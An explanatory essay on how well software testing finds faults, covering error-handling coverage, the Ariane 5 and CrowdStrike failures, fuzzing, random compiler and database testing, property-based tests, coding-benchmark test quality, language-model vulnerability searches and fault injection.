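The 17 trivial mistakes are weaker evidence for coverage. In 12 of them, the handler ignored the error or only wrote it to a log. Here is a simplified version of one from HBase, in Python:

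```
remove_old_metadata(region)
try:
    split(region)
except Exception:
    log.error("split failed")   # the fix added a retry here
```

HBase splits a region that grows too large in two. In this failure, it removed the old region's record before the split failed, so the data was lost. A test that forces `split` to fail will run every line of this code without crashing, so it exposes the fault only if it then checks that the data still exists. Code review or an automatic check of the source code could find such an error handler without running it. Yuan and colleagues wrote a checker for three simple patterns of this kind, and developers of nine distributed systems confirmed or fixed 143 of the problems it found.

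The sample has only 48 catastrophic failures, and 21 of them come from HBase. Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is roughly 44% to 71%. Yuan and colleagues note that their data leave out the many errors that the systems handled correctly. Without those errors, the study can't measure how often error handling goes wrong, though it does show that bad error handling was behind most of the worst failures.

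### How much error-handling code tests run

Yuan and colleagues inferred from the failures that nobody had properly tested some of the error handlers. In *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021) directly measured test coverage of exception-handling code in 27 Java libraries, all more than ten years old. In Java, a `throw` statement signals an error, a `try` block contains code that might cause one, and a `catch` block handles it.

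The libraries' tests ran a median of 82% of all instructions. The median was 83% in `try` blocks, but 45% in `catch` blocks and 43% for `throw` statements. DBCP, a library that manages database connections, had one of the largest gaps. Its tests ran 92% of the instructions in `try` blocks and 3% of those in `catch` blocks.

Lima and colleagues also planted 12,331 artificial faults in the error-handling code, for example by deleting a `catch` block or a `throw` statement. The libraries' tests detected 68% of them, and Lima and colleagues call the test suites effective. The coverage figures cast doubt on this result. In BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs, the tests ran 1% of the `throw` instructions but supposedly detected 73% of the deleted `throw` statements. Some of the altered programs may have failed to compile, and the tool could have counted those failures as detections.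 The coverage figures are therefore more informative than the 68%.

Tests often skip error-handling code even in mature projects, and faults in such code caused nearly all the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems that Yuan and colleagues studied. The libraries were not among those systems, so the two studies don't establish that low coverage of error handlers leads to catastrophic failures. A list of uncovered `catch` blocks would still give a team a better guide to where such failures might start than the overall coverage percentage.

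### Ariane 5

Other failures occurred in code that had run many times. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) attributes the loss to the simultaneous failure of the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's position and movement.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how the rocket's active and backup inertial reference units failed together. Their software came largely from the earlier Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the sensors before launch and, because of an old Ariane 4 requirement, kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it no longer served any purpose. This function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane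 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The code didn't handle the resulting error, so the active unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke up.

The overflow triggered the failure but doesn't fully explain it, as BTW Media notes. The faulty conversion had worked on Ariane 4 flights, so a coverage tool would have marked it as tested. Engineers had tested the inertial units, but not with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. In simulations of the whole rocket, a program replaced the real units and supplied their expected output. The code, the specification and the tests all depended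 on velocities staying within the range that was safe on Ariane 4.

Testing the inertial software with an Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault. Investigators did this after the explosion, using data from the flight, and reproduced the failure. The spare unit gave no protection because it ran the same program and so had all the same faults. Even programs written by separate authors often share some faults.

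### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software includes a program called the sensor, which monitors each computer from deep inside the operating system. The company regularly updates the sensor with data files that contain new rules for recognising attacks. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of Windows computers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition of one type of rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them (Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024) reports the same numbers). The following Python function is a simplified illustration, not CrowdStrike's code:

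```
def matches(rule, inputs):      # 21 fields in rule, 20 values in inputs
    return all(field == "*" or field == inputs[i]
               for i, field in enumerate(rule))
```

An asterisk is a wildcard that matches anything. If the last field is a wildcard, the function never reads a 21st value and works normally. If the last field contains a specific value and the first 20 match, the function tries to read a 21st value that doesn't exist. Python would report an error here, but the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

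CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but with a wildcard in the 21st field. This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* also gives this as the reason initial testing missed the problem. The first rules the company sent to customers had a wildcard there too, and they worked for months. A tester could reach full coverage of the function above, and even satisfy MC/DC, using rules with specific values in the other fields.

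CrowdStrike also had a separate program that checked each new file before release. Like the rule definition, it was wrongly written for a sensor that supplied 21 values, so it approved the faulty file. Twenty-one test rules, each with a specific value in a different field, would have exposed the fault if run on the real sensor. Loading the finished file on a few Windows computers before sending it to everyone would also have exposed it.

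The sensor also lacked a check that the value it was about to read existed, which is another case of missing code. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says that the company added one on 25 July. With that check, the sensor should not crash on a faulty file of this kind, even if nobody finds the fault before release.

### Severe incidents and hindsight

Organisations publish investigations of this length when the damage is large. They seldom describe the faults that the same tests caught before release, so we can't use these incidents to calculate how often testing works. Ariane 5 and CrowdStrike show that heavily used code can fail on a new kind of input, but not whether such failures are more common than failures in code that nobody ran. Yuan and colleagues' random sample is better for that question, although it also includes only failures that somebody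 reported and considered serious.

Investigators also know what went wrong before they ask which test was missing. A test with a specific value in the 21st field seems obvious now, but in early 2024 it was one of a great many that CrowdStrike could have added. Investigators' instructions can also direct them toward testing. Six days after the Ariane explosion, the Board's instructions already included finding out whether the qualification and acceptance tests had been appropriate, according to ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996). Investigators with that task will probably write more about testing than those who start with budgets or management. A company investigating itself also has an interest in which causes it emphasises.

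Some claims about missing tests are easier to trust because investigators can run the proposed test on the old software. The Ariane investigators did this with simulations that reproduced the complete chain of events. Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the 198 failures they studied and judged that unit tests could reproduce 77% of all 198. But reproducing a known failure only proves that the test was possible, not how likely anyone was to think of it beforehand.

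## Random and adversarial bug-finding in heavily tested software

Random testing and fuzzing have found hundreds of faults in compilers and databases that already had very large test suites. In two campaigns the researchers also measured coverage, so we can compare the faults the tools found with how much code they ran.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

The first fuzzers generated inputs blindly. The developers of the database engine SQLite think fuzzing became effective only in 2014, with Michal Zalewski's American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). AFL adds instructions to the program under test that record which branches each input takes. It then repeats a short loop:

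1. Choose an input from a store, which at first holds a few ordinary samples.
2. Alter it, for example by changing some bytes or deleting a piece.
3. Run the program on the altered input.
4. If the program crashes or violates some other check, report the input.
5. If the run reached code that no earlier run had reached, add the input to the store. Otherwise throw it away.

The fifth step makes an enormous difference. Take a program that crashes when its input begins with the letters FUZZ and checks them one at a time:

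```
if s[0] == "F":
    if s[1] == "U":
        if s[2] == "Z":
            if s[3] == "Z":
                crash()
```

A fuzzer that generates four random bytes at a time needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to reach the crash. A fuzzer can instead start from four wrong bytes and, on each attempt, pick a stored input at random and set one random byte to a random value. The first time it puts an F in first place, the program takes a new branch and the fuzzer stores that input. It finds the other letters the same way and reaches the crash after about 10,000 attempts.

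This works only when getting closer to a fault also reaches new code. If the program compared all four letters in a single step, the fuzzer would discard an input with three correct letters. The FFmpeg fault is similar, because a frame with 60,000 slices runs the same code as one with 600.

A fuzzer uses coverage to decide which inputs to alter next, and high coverage at the end of a fuzzing campaign does not measure the program's quality. Most of the inputs the fuzzer keeps never expose a fault. SQLite's developers rerun a few thousand of the most interesting ones as ordinary tests, and most of those never exposed a bug either.

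A fuzzer's oracle determines what it reports in the fourth step. Besides memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer, a fuzzer can use assertions, which halt a program when a condition its developers rely on is false. This catches a corrupted state before the program can discard it. The core of SQLite contains 6,754 assertions, and most of the problems AFL found in SQLite were failed assertions. AFL also found a fair number of crashes, but only a few cases where SQLite computed a wrong answer.

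### Random programs for C compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers. Csmith builds each program from a grammar, using 80 probabilities that the researchers tuned by hand to get a balanced mix of language features. It doesn't use coverage to guide generation.

Nobody knows what a random program should print, so Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's program printed something different from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The method requires programs with only one correct result, which are hard to generate in C. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiler may do anything. Most of the complexity of Csmith, their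 program generator, comes from avoiding them.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, the best-known open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. At least eight times, application developers independently ran into a bug that Csmith had already found, so at least some of the bugs affect real applications.

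Yang and colleagues expected the random programs to run large parts of the compilers that the existing tests had missed. They measured this by adding 10,000 of the programs to the test suites of GCC and of Clang, the part of the LLVM project that compiles C:

| Compiler and measure | Own test suite | With 10,000 random programs |
|---|---|---|
| GCC, lines | 75.13% | 75.58% |
| GCC, branches | 46.26% | 47.11% |
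| Clang, lines | 74.54% | 74.69% |
| Clang, branches | 59.22% | 59.48% |

The researchers call the increase in coverage so small that they consider it a negative result, and guess that line and branch coverage are too shallow to capture what Csmith does. The experiment doesn't establish that every bug was in code the old tests had run, because the 10,000 programs were a small fraction of those Csmith generated and the researchers did not check each bug. But someone looking only at a suite's coverage would have seen almost no sign that adding these programs was worthwhile.

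One of the LLVM bugs shows how tests can cover faulty code without exposing the fault. A compiler can simplify "x equals c₁ or x is less than c₂" to "x is less than c₂" if the constant c₁ is less than the constant c₂. LLVM checked this condition but compared the constants as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into 4,294,967,293. It therefore treated 0 as less than −3 and simplified "x equals 0 or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3", which is wrong when x is 0. Two tests with positive constants, one that meets the condition and one that doesn't, would take both branches of the check and pass.

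A vote among compilers fails if most of them make the same mistake, as some of Knight and Leveson's programs did. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most of the bugs are in steps that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. However, their method could not have detected a mistake that all the compilers shared.

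Csmith found far fewer bugs in CompCert than in the other compilers. CompCert's developers had proved mathematically that its main steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found several bugs in the unproved parts, and the developers responded by extending the proofs. After about six years of computing time, Csmith had found no case in which the CompCert version under development in early 2011 generated incorrect code.

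### SQLite's full coverage and the bugs it missed

GCC's own tests missed a quarter of its lines, so its developers could hope that better coverage would have caught more bugs. The tests for SQLite, which most phones and web browsers use to store data, already reach 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC of its core library, according to *How SQLite Is Tested*, a page its developers last updated in April 2026. The project has 590 times as much test code as library code. One of its four main test systems compares the answers to 7.2 million queries with those of other databases.

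Rigger and Su (2020), in *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis*, tested SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL for about three months with a tool called SQLancer. SQLite already had full MC/DC, and several fuzzers were running on it. SQLancer still found 65 bugs in SQLite, along with 25 in MySQL and 9 in PostgreSQL. Here is a simplified version of a SQLite bug that dated from 2013:

```
CREATE TABLE t(c);
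CREATE INDEX i ON t(1) WHERE c NOT NULL;
INSERT INTO t VALUES (0), (1), (2), (3), (NULL);
SELECT * FROM t WHERE c IS NOT 1;
```

The second line creates an index (a structure that speeds up searches) that leaves out rows where c is NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. The query should return 0, 2, 3 and NULL. SQLite's code relied on the false assumption that "c is not 1" rules out NULL, so it used the index and left NULL out of the result. Comparing results across databases would not have caught this bug, because MySQL and PostgreSQL don't accept the query.

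SQLancer's oracle avoids the problem by checking one row at a time. It picks a row at random, here the one with NULL, and generates a random condition. A small interpreter inside SQLancer evaluates the condition for that row alone. If the condition is false, the tool puts NOT in front of it, and if the result is NULL, it adds a test for NULL. The condition is now true for the chosen row, so a query that uses it must return that row. If the database doesn't return it, there is probably a bug. The interpreter can be simple because it never searches a table or uses an index.

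A later SQLancer oracle, which *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction* (2020) describes, uses a relation between two queries. Databases take shortcuts when a query asks only for matching rows. If the query instead asks for the value of the condition in every row, there are no rows to skip and so little room for a shortcut. The number of rows that the first query returns should equal the number of times the second gives "true". In the example above, the first query returns three rows, while this one should give "true" four times:

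```
SELECT c IS NOT 1 FROM t;
```

A mismatch between the two queries' results shows that something is wrong, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to either. SQLite's developers make a related comparison by running most of their tests twice, with optimisations on and off. But that only covers queries already in the suite, whereas SQLancer generates thousands of new statements a second.

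The missing-row check found 46 of the 65 bugs in SQLite. Error messages that should never appear, such as one reporting a corrupted database file, revealed another 17, and crashes revealed only 2. A fuzzer that detected only crashes would have missed the other 63.

SQLancer covered much less of SQLite than the developers' own tests do, reaching 43.0% of lines and 38.4% of branches in a separate 24-hour run. These percentages aren't directly comparable with SQLite's 100%, because they include code outside the core and the 100% figure doesn't. SQLancer also changed during the three months. Still, it found dozens of faults that the developers' tests had missed despite their full coverage of the core.

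Many of these faults depended on unusual combinations of features. Of the bug reports for SQLite, 17 involved indexes and 11 involved special rules for comparing text. A suite can test every branch of both features without using them together. A program with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features and 161,700 groups of three, and neither branch coverage nor MC/DC requires a test of each. The reduced test cases averaged under four lines of SQL, and 90% of the bug reports used a single table.

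SQLite's developers describe most of the bugs Manuel Rigger found as obscure corner cases and say that a good number were in unreleased features. They also classified 14 of the bugs as critical and 8 as severe, although Rigger and Su warn that the labels weren't consistent. The bug counts aren't a measure of the three databases' relative quality, because Rigger and Su concentrated on SQLite. Its developers usually fixed bugs within a day, which let the researchers continue testing without finding the same bug again.

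A later version of SQLancer, described in *Testing Database Engines via Query Plan Guidance* (2023), steers towards databases for which the engine chooses new query plans, the sequences of steps it uses to answer queries. This is the same idea as coverage-guided fuzzing, but applied to query plans instead of code. It found 53 new bugs in SQLite and two other engines, and three of the SQLite bugs were more than six years old. *DIRT* (2026) notes that each new oracle for SQLancer has required enough work for a research paper of its own.

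### Why full MC/DC and fuzzing pull against each other

SQLite's developers think that aiming for full MC/DC can make code more vulnerable to fuzzing. Suppose a programmer is sure that a record always exists. A simple check for a missing record could prevent a crash if the programmer is wrong. But as far as anyone knows, no test can make the check fail, so one of its branches stays uncovered. A team that must reach 100% coverage is tempted to delete the check, and then a fuzzer may find an input for which the record is missing.

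SQLite's developers use macros named ALWAYS and NEVER to mark defensive conditions that they expect to be always true or always false. In the released program, these checks work normally. In most test runs, the program stops if a condition takes the unexpected value. When the developers measure coverage, the macros turn the conditions into constants, so the compiler creates no branch to cover. The 100% coverage figure therefore excludes these defensive branches.

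In the experience of SQLite's developers, MC/DC makes code robust in normal use, while fuzzing makes it robust against malicious attack. This is one project's judgement, not an experimental result, but the project has pursued both goals for years. Fuzzers found many problems at first, and fuzzing now uses most of the project's computing time for testing. One of its fuzzers, dbsqlfuzz, alters the SQL and the database file together and found faults that fuzzers altering only one of them had missed. It checks about 500 million cases a day. (The developers also cite one billion, but 16 processor cores each running 400 cases a second come to about 550 million.) Since the developers added dbsqlfuzz, bug reports from outside fuzzers have almost stopped.

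The developers still maintain full coverage. They say it lets them quickly fix the bugs that fuzzers find, with little risk of breaking something else, and that it has made possible years of new features and speed improvements. But they think the effort is probably not worthwhile for a typical application.

### Property-based tests against unit tests

Property-based testing brings random inputs into an ordinary test suite. *Teralizer* (2025), which converts unit tests into property-based ones, illustrates the benefit with a function that returns a number's absolute value:

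```
def absolute(x):
    return x if x >= 0 else -x
```

A unit test that checks only `absolute(0) == 0` still passes if a mutation tool changes the function's `>=` to `==`. A property-based test that checks that the result is never negative would fail as soon as the generator produces a positive number, because the altered function returns −5 for 5.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) compared property-based tests with unit tests in 40 projects that use Hypothesis, the most popular Python tool for property-based testing. On average, each property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as each unit test. A property-based test runs on many inputs, while a unit test usually runs on one or a few, but property-based tests found 76% of the mutants they detected within the first 20 inputs. The most effective properties were simple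 ones, such as checking for exceptions, checking that a collection contains an item, or checking a result's type.

Unit tests detected more mutants in total than property-based tests did, because the projects had many more unit tests. According to counts from the same study, relayed in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026), unit tests found 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants that at least one test detected, and property-based tests found 467. By subtraction, the unit tests missed 245 of these mutants (15%) and the property-based tests missed 1,143 (71%).

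Canedo's own project had a much smaller gain. He wrote 12 property-based test suites for an air traffic control simulator, and of 366 mutants, they detected only 3 that the hand-written tests had missed. The cause was often the oracle. One test checked that a holding pattern, the oval a waiting aircraft flies, was twice as wide as the turning radius. A mutant lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank the radius by 24%, far more than the 6% the test allowed. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same altered code.

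More random inputs would never have exposed this mutant, because the measured and expected widths always changed together. When Canedo took the expected value from published flight procedures instead, the tests detected 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the simulator. When he changed a test that worked well so that it took its expected value from the program, it lost 4 of 19 detections. These results come from one system and one author, but he predicted each effect before measuring it.

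### Generated tests for coding benchmarks

Weak tests also distort comparisons between language models that write code. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, has 164 short Python tasks and counts a solution as correct if it passes a handful of hand-written tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates many more tests for each task. A language model writes initial inputs, and a program then alters them repeatedly, much as a fuzzer does. The benchmark's reference solution supplies the expected results.

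The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as the original HumanEval. GPT-4's share of correct first attempts dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, so roughly one in seven of the solutions that had passed was wrong. Two open models that had scored below ChatGPT on the old tests scored above it on the new ones. Liu and colleagues also had to correct mistakes in some of the reference solutions before using them as an oracle.

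Newer benchmarks use larger tasks, and their tests can reject correct solutions instead of accepting wrong ones. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a real problem in an open-source project, and the fix is checked with tests from that project. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Generating more inputs, as EvalPlus does, would not fix such tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it no longer considers the benchmark a useful measure of coding ability.

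### The rising cost of new discoveries

Random search finds the easy faults first. Suppose a program has one fault that a tenth of all inputs trigger, another that a hundredth trigger, then a thousandth, and so on. The expected number of faults found after n inputs is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right],$$

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that trigger fault i. This comes to about 2.7 faults after 1,000 inputs and 3.7 after 10,000. Each additional fault takes ten times as many inputs as the one before.

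*Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports on experiments that ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of computing time in total. Twice as many machines find the same known bugs in half the time. But finding linearly more new bugs in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines, and each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines. Covering new code also takes exponentially more machines.

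The steep cost applies to doing more of the same fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, no longer finds old bugs in SQLite, though it occasionally finds new ones as the code changes. SQLancer still found dozens of bugs because its oracle recognised failures that the other fuzzers missed. When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, changing the inputs it generates or the failures it can recognise may help more than buying machines.

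Bugs are rare, so researchers often compare fuzzers by the coverage they achieve rather than the bugs they find. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours each. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found, but the two measures did not strongly agree on which fuzzer was better.

Coverage can correlate strongly with the number of bugs found and still fail to identify the best fuzzer. Imagine three fuzzers that cover 40%, 70% and 72% of a program and find 5, 20 and 17 bugs. The correlation is 0.97 because the first fuzzer is far behind on both measures, but the fuzzer with the highest coverage doesn't find the most bugs. Coverage is good enough to rule out a poor fuzzer but unreliable for choosing between two good ones. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing the input generators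 of property-based testing tools, avoids this problem by planting hand-picked faults and counting how many each generator finds.

### Language models that look for faults

A human attacker reads the code, suspects a weakness, tests for it, and tries something else if that fails. Language models can now work the same way, so using them to search for faults is a form of adversarial testing. Some approaches combine this with the methods above. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, a model infers general properties from a Python module's code and documentation, writes property-based tests for them, and reviews any failures before reporting a bug.

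Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a program's source code and a running copy isolated from the internet, and asked it to find a vulnerability. To spread the search, they assigned each run a different file. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the runs started with the highest-rated files. This resembles Hamlet and Taylor's "suspicion testing", with the model's ratings in place of the designer's suspicions. A final run filtered out reports that were technically correct but trivial.

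In a standard comparison, several models were run once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. The worst crash from each run was graded on a five-level severity scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, compared with about 250 to 275 for each of two earlier Anthropic models. It also reached the highest level on ten fully patched programs, while neither earlier model got past the third. Because the collection exists for fuzzing, the programs' developers had probably already fixed most of the bugs that simpler searches could find.

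Carlini and colleagues claim to have found thousands more serious vulnerabilities, but outsiders could check very few in April 2026 because developers had fixed less than 1% of them. Security contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The team says it sends its most severe finds for review first, so these reports may not be typical of the rest. The cost of a find is also hard to state fairly, because the run that found a 27-year-old fault in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50 but was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000.

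curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, provides an independent check. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos analysis of about 178,000 lines of its code in May 2026, from someone else with access to the model. He describes the outcome in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

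The difference in accuracy probably has much to do with the oracle. When Carlini and colleagues used an earlier model to find memory errors in Firefox, AddressSanitizer could confirm each one, and all 112 bugs they reported were real. The curl analysis found no memory errors. Each suspicion was checked by rereading the source code, so "confirmed" meant only that the model still considered the code wrong. A crash detector can't determine whether a documented limitation counts as a vulnerability, because that depends on what curl should do.

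Curl had been through years of fuzzing and conventional code analysis before Mythos searched it. In the eight to ten months before that search, other AI tools had also prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than earlier tools, and he concludes that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. He also says the first tools had easier bugs to find, so one analysis of one project can't settle how the models compare.

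He is much more positive about AI analysis in general and considers it significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser. The tools can detect when code doesn't match its comment or contradicts the specification of a network protocol. Neither a coverage tool nor a fuzzer that only detects crashes can do this. Language models may therefore find missing code, provided that a comment, a manual or a standard describes what the code should have done.

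## Fault-injection trials

Fault injection deliberately makes programs crash or stop responding. Large services consist of many programs that call one another over a network, and any of them can fail in these ways even when the input is ordinary. Fuzzing and property-based testing vary a program's input but usually leave everything around the program working.

*SequenceFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which an online shop's checkout program asks a payment program to charge a customer, and the charge goes through but the network loses the reply. The checkout program gets no reply, and if it tries again, it may charge the customer twice. The order is the same as thousands that succeed, so a tester could generate millions of different orders and never see the failure unless a reply happened to get lost.

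In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon explain why programs handle the failure of another machine badly. A program can detect the failure only by a message not arriving, and it can't distinguish a lost message from a late one.

### The procedure

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastFI*, summarise the usual procedure, which engineers call chaos engineering when they apply it to live systems. With the clean-up at the end, it has five steps:

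1. Choose a measurable sign of normal behaviour, such as the share of orders that succeed.
2. Choose a fault and predict that the measure will stay normal despite it. The fault can be an error return, a crash, a delay, a lost message or a network split, which stops some machines from communicating with others.
3. Inject the fault while the system is handling requests.
4. Compare the measure with its value when there is no fault.
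5. Remove the fault and check that the system recovers.

Some failures appear only after the network recovers. Chronos, a program that schedules jobs on a cluster of machines, lost contact with part of its cluster during a test and chose a new leader, as it should. Once the connection was restored, Chronos registered with the cluster's resource manager as if it were a new program. The manager had already assigned every machine to the old registration, so no new jobs started.

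Fault injection also runs the error-handling code that ordinary tests often skip, and that Yuan and colleagues found behind most catastrophic failures.

### The number of possible faults

Suppose a system has 100 components and up to four of them can fail together. The number of combinations is

$$\binom{100}{1}+\binom{100}{2}+\binom{100}{3}+\binom{100}{4} = 100+4{,}950+161{,}700+3{,}921{,}225 = 4{,}087{,}975.$$

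In a system of 100 components, testing every combination of up to four failures would take almost eight years at one minute per experiment. With no limit on how many components can fail together, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A hundred components is realistic, since Alvaro and Andrus, in their slides *monkeys in lab coats ii*, count about 100 services in the Netflix system they tested.

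This count ignores timing, which decides whether the lost payment message causes any harm. SequenceFI's developers calculate how many ways there are to time a single fault. If a request makes N calls to other programs, each call has four observable moments (the request is sent and received, and so is the response). A fault can hit any of the N calls, and the tester might require that r particular moments have already passed, which gives

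$$N\binom{4N}{r}$$

possibilities. For a ticket-booking request with 25 calls and r = 3, that is about 4.04 million, even though only one thing goes wrong.

### Choosing faults by hand

An expert can skip most of these combinations. According to Alvaro and Tymon, a chaos engineer talks to the teams behind each service, studies records of how requests travel between services, and looks for places where the backup arrangements seem weak. This works, but the engineer has to repeat it whenever the services change, and the knowledge stays with that one person.

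Testers can use coverage to rule out some useless experiments without any expertise. *ProFIPy* (2020) describes a tool that first runs the test workload without faults and records which possible injection points the workload reaches. The tool then skips the rest, since a fault in code that never runs has no effect.

### Removing the supports of a successful run

Lineage-driven fault injection, which Peter Alvaro and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a request that succeeded and asks what it depended on. Suppose a web page needs a page server, plus either a cache or a database that holds the same data. Let each variable below be true if that component fails. The page fails only if something breaks on both routes:

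$$(\text{server} \lor \text{cache}) \land (\text{server} \lor \text{database}).$$

The smallest combinations that satisfy this formula are the server alone, and the cache together with the database. Three components can fail in seven combinations, but the tester needs only these two experiments. If the page still loads without the cache and the database, the system must have a third route. The record of that run shows the route, so the tool adds it to the formula and solves again. Every experiment therefore either exposes a failure or rules out some future experiments.

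*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes using the method at Netflix on the request that loads the application and a member's first list of videos. The tool's initial data showed only that the list came from a cache. When the tool made the cache fail, the list still appeared because a group of other services rebuilt it. From then on, the tool made the cache fail only in combination with one of those services.

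The tool ran out of untested combinations after just under 200 experiments, having found 11 new critical failures that could stop people from watching videos. Several required more than one fault. Alvaro and colleagues compare the 200 experiments with the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, which nobody would test in full. It would be fairer to compare them with 200 randomly chosen experiments on the same request, but they don't report that comparison for Netflix. They do say their earlier prototype found bugs in communication protocols with orders of magnitude fewer runs than random injection.

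Netflix's programs often returned a success code when the customer saw an error, so the team used reports from customers' devices, rather than status codes, as the oracle. It injected each fault into several requests and counted a bug only if more than 75% of those requests failed. Some faults also disabled the error reports, so the team treated missing reports as failures.

The method can become slow when a system has many long alternative routes. If a request has four routes with 30 calls each and no call in common, a minimal combination takes one call from each route, so there are 30⁴ = 810,000 minimal combinations. FastFI's developers found that a standard solver could take more than 164,661 seconds, or almost two days, to solve the formula for a request of this size.

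### Random network splits

Random selection has found many failures in databases, despite the large number of possible combinations. The best-known tool, Kyle Kingsbury's Jepsen, sends random reads and writes to a small cluster, splits the network at random and later reconnects it. A checker then compares the recorded results with the database's stated guarantees.

*Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?* (Majumdar and Niksic, 2018) lists more than a dozen systems, including Postgres, Redis, MongoDB, Cassandra and Kafka, in which Kingsbury found problems using Jepsen. These were released products that companies relied on. Jepsen usually exposed a problem within seconds, although preparing the test for a new system took skill.

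One of the problems was in etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, or nodes. One node is the leader, and etcd had an option that sent every read to the leader so that clients would always get the latest value. In one test, a network split left the leader and one other node on one side and three nodes on the other. The three elected a new leader and changed a value from 0 to 1. The old leader had not detected that it had been replaced, and still returned 0. In response, the developers added another option that requires a majority of nodes to agree on every read.

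Majumdar and Niksic explain that random splits reveal such problems quickly because most of the failures depend on the positions of only a few nodes. For example, a fault might appear when node A is cut off from nodes B and C, which stay together. If a coin toss decides each node's side, B and C each have a 1/2 chance of landing on the opposite side from A, so the chance of the required split is 1/4. The other nodes can land on either side, so the size of the cluster makes almost no difference.

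The exact probability is slightly higher, because a split needs at least one node on each side and the tester repeats the toss if all n nodes land together:

$$p=\frac{2^{n-3}}{2^{n-1}-1} > \frac{1}{4}.$$

This is 27% for five nodes and almost exactly 25% for a hundred. The probability that ten random splits all miss is at most (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%.

A tester doesn't know in advance which nodes play the roles of A, B and C, and may want to cover every possible choice. If there are m choices and a random split covers each with probability at least p, then N splits leave at least one uncovered with a probability of at most m(1 − p)ᴺ. Majumdar and Niksic show that this is no more than ε if

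$$N \ge \frac{\ln m + \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{p}.$$

With five nodes there are 30 choices, and 26 random splits cover them all with a probability of at least 95%. With 100 nodes there are 485,100 choices, but 65 splits are enough for the same probability, because the number of splits needed grows with the logarithm of the number of choices.

This requires p to be reasonably large. If the fault appears only when one particular node is cut off from all the others, a random split of five nodes has a 1 in 15 chance of producing it, while for 100 nodes the chance is practically zero. Random bytes are also very unlikely to produce FFmpeg's frame of 65,536 slices.

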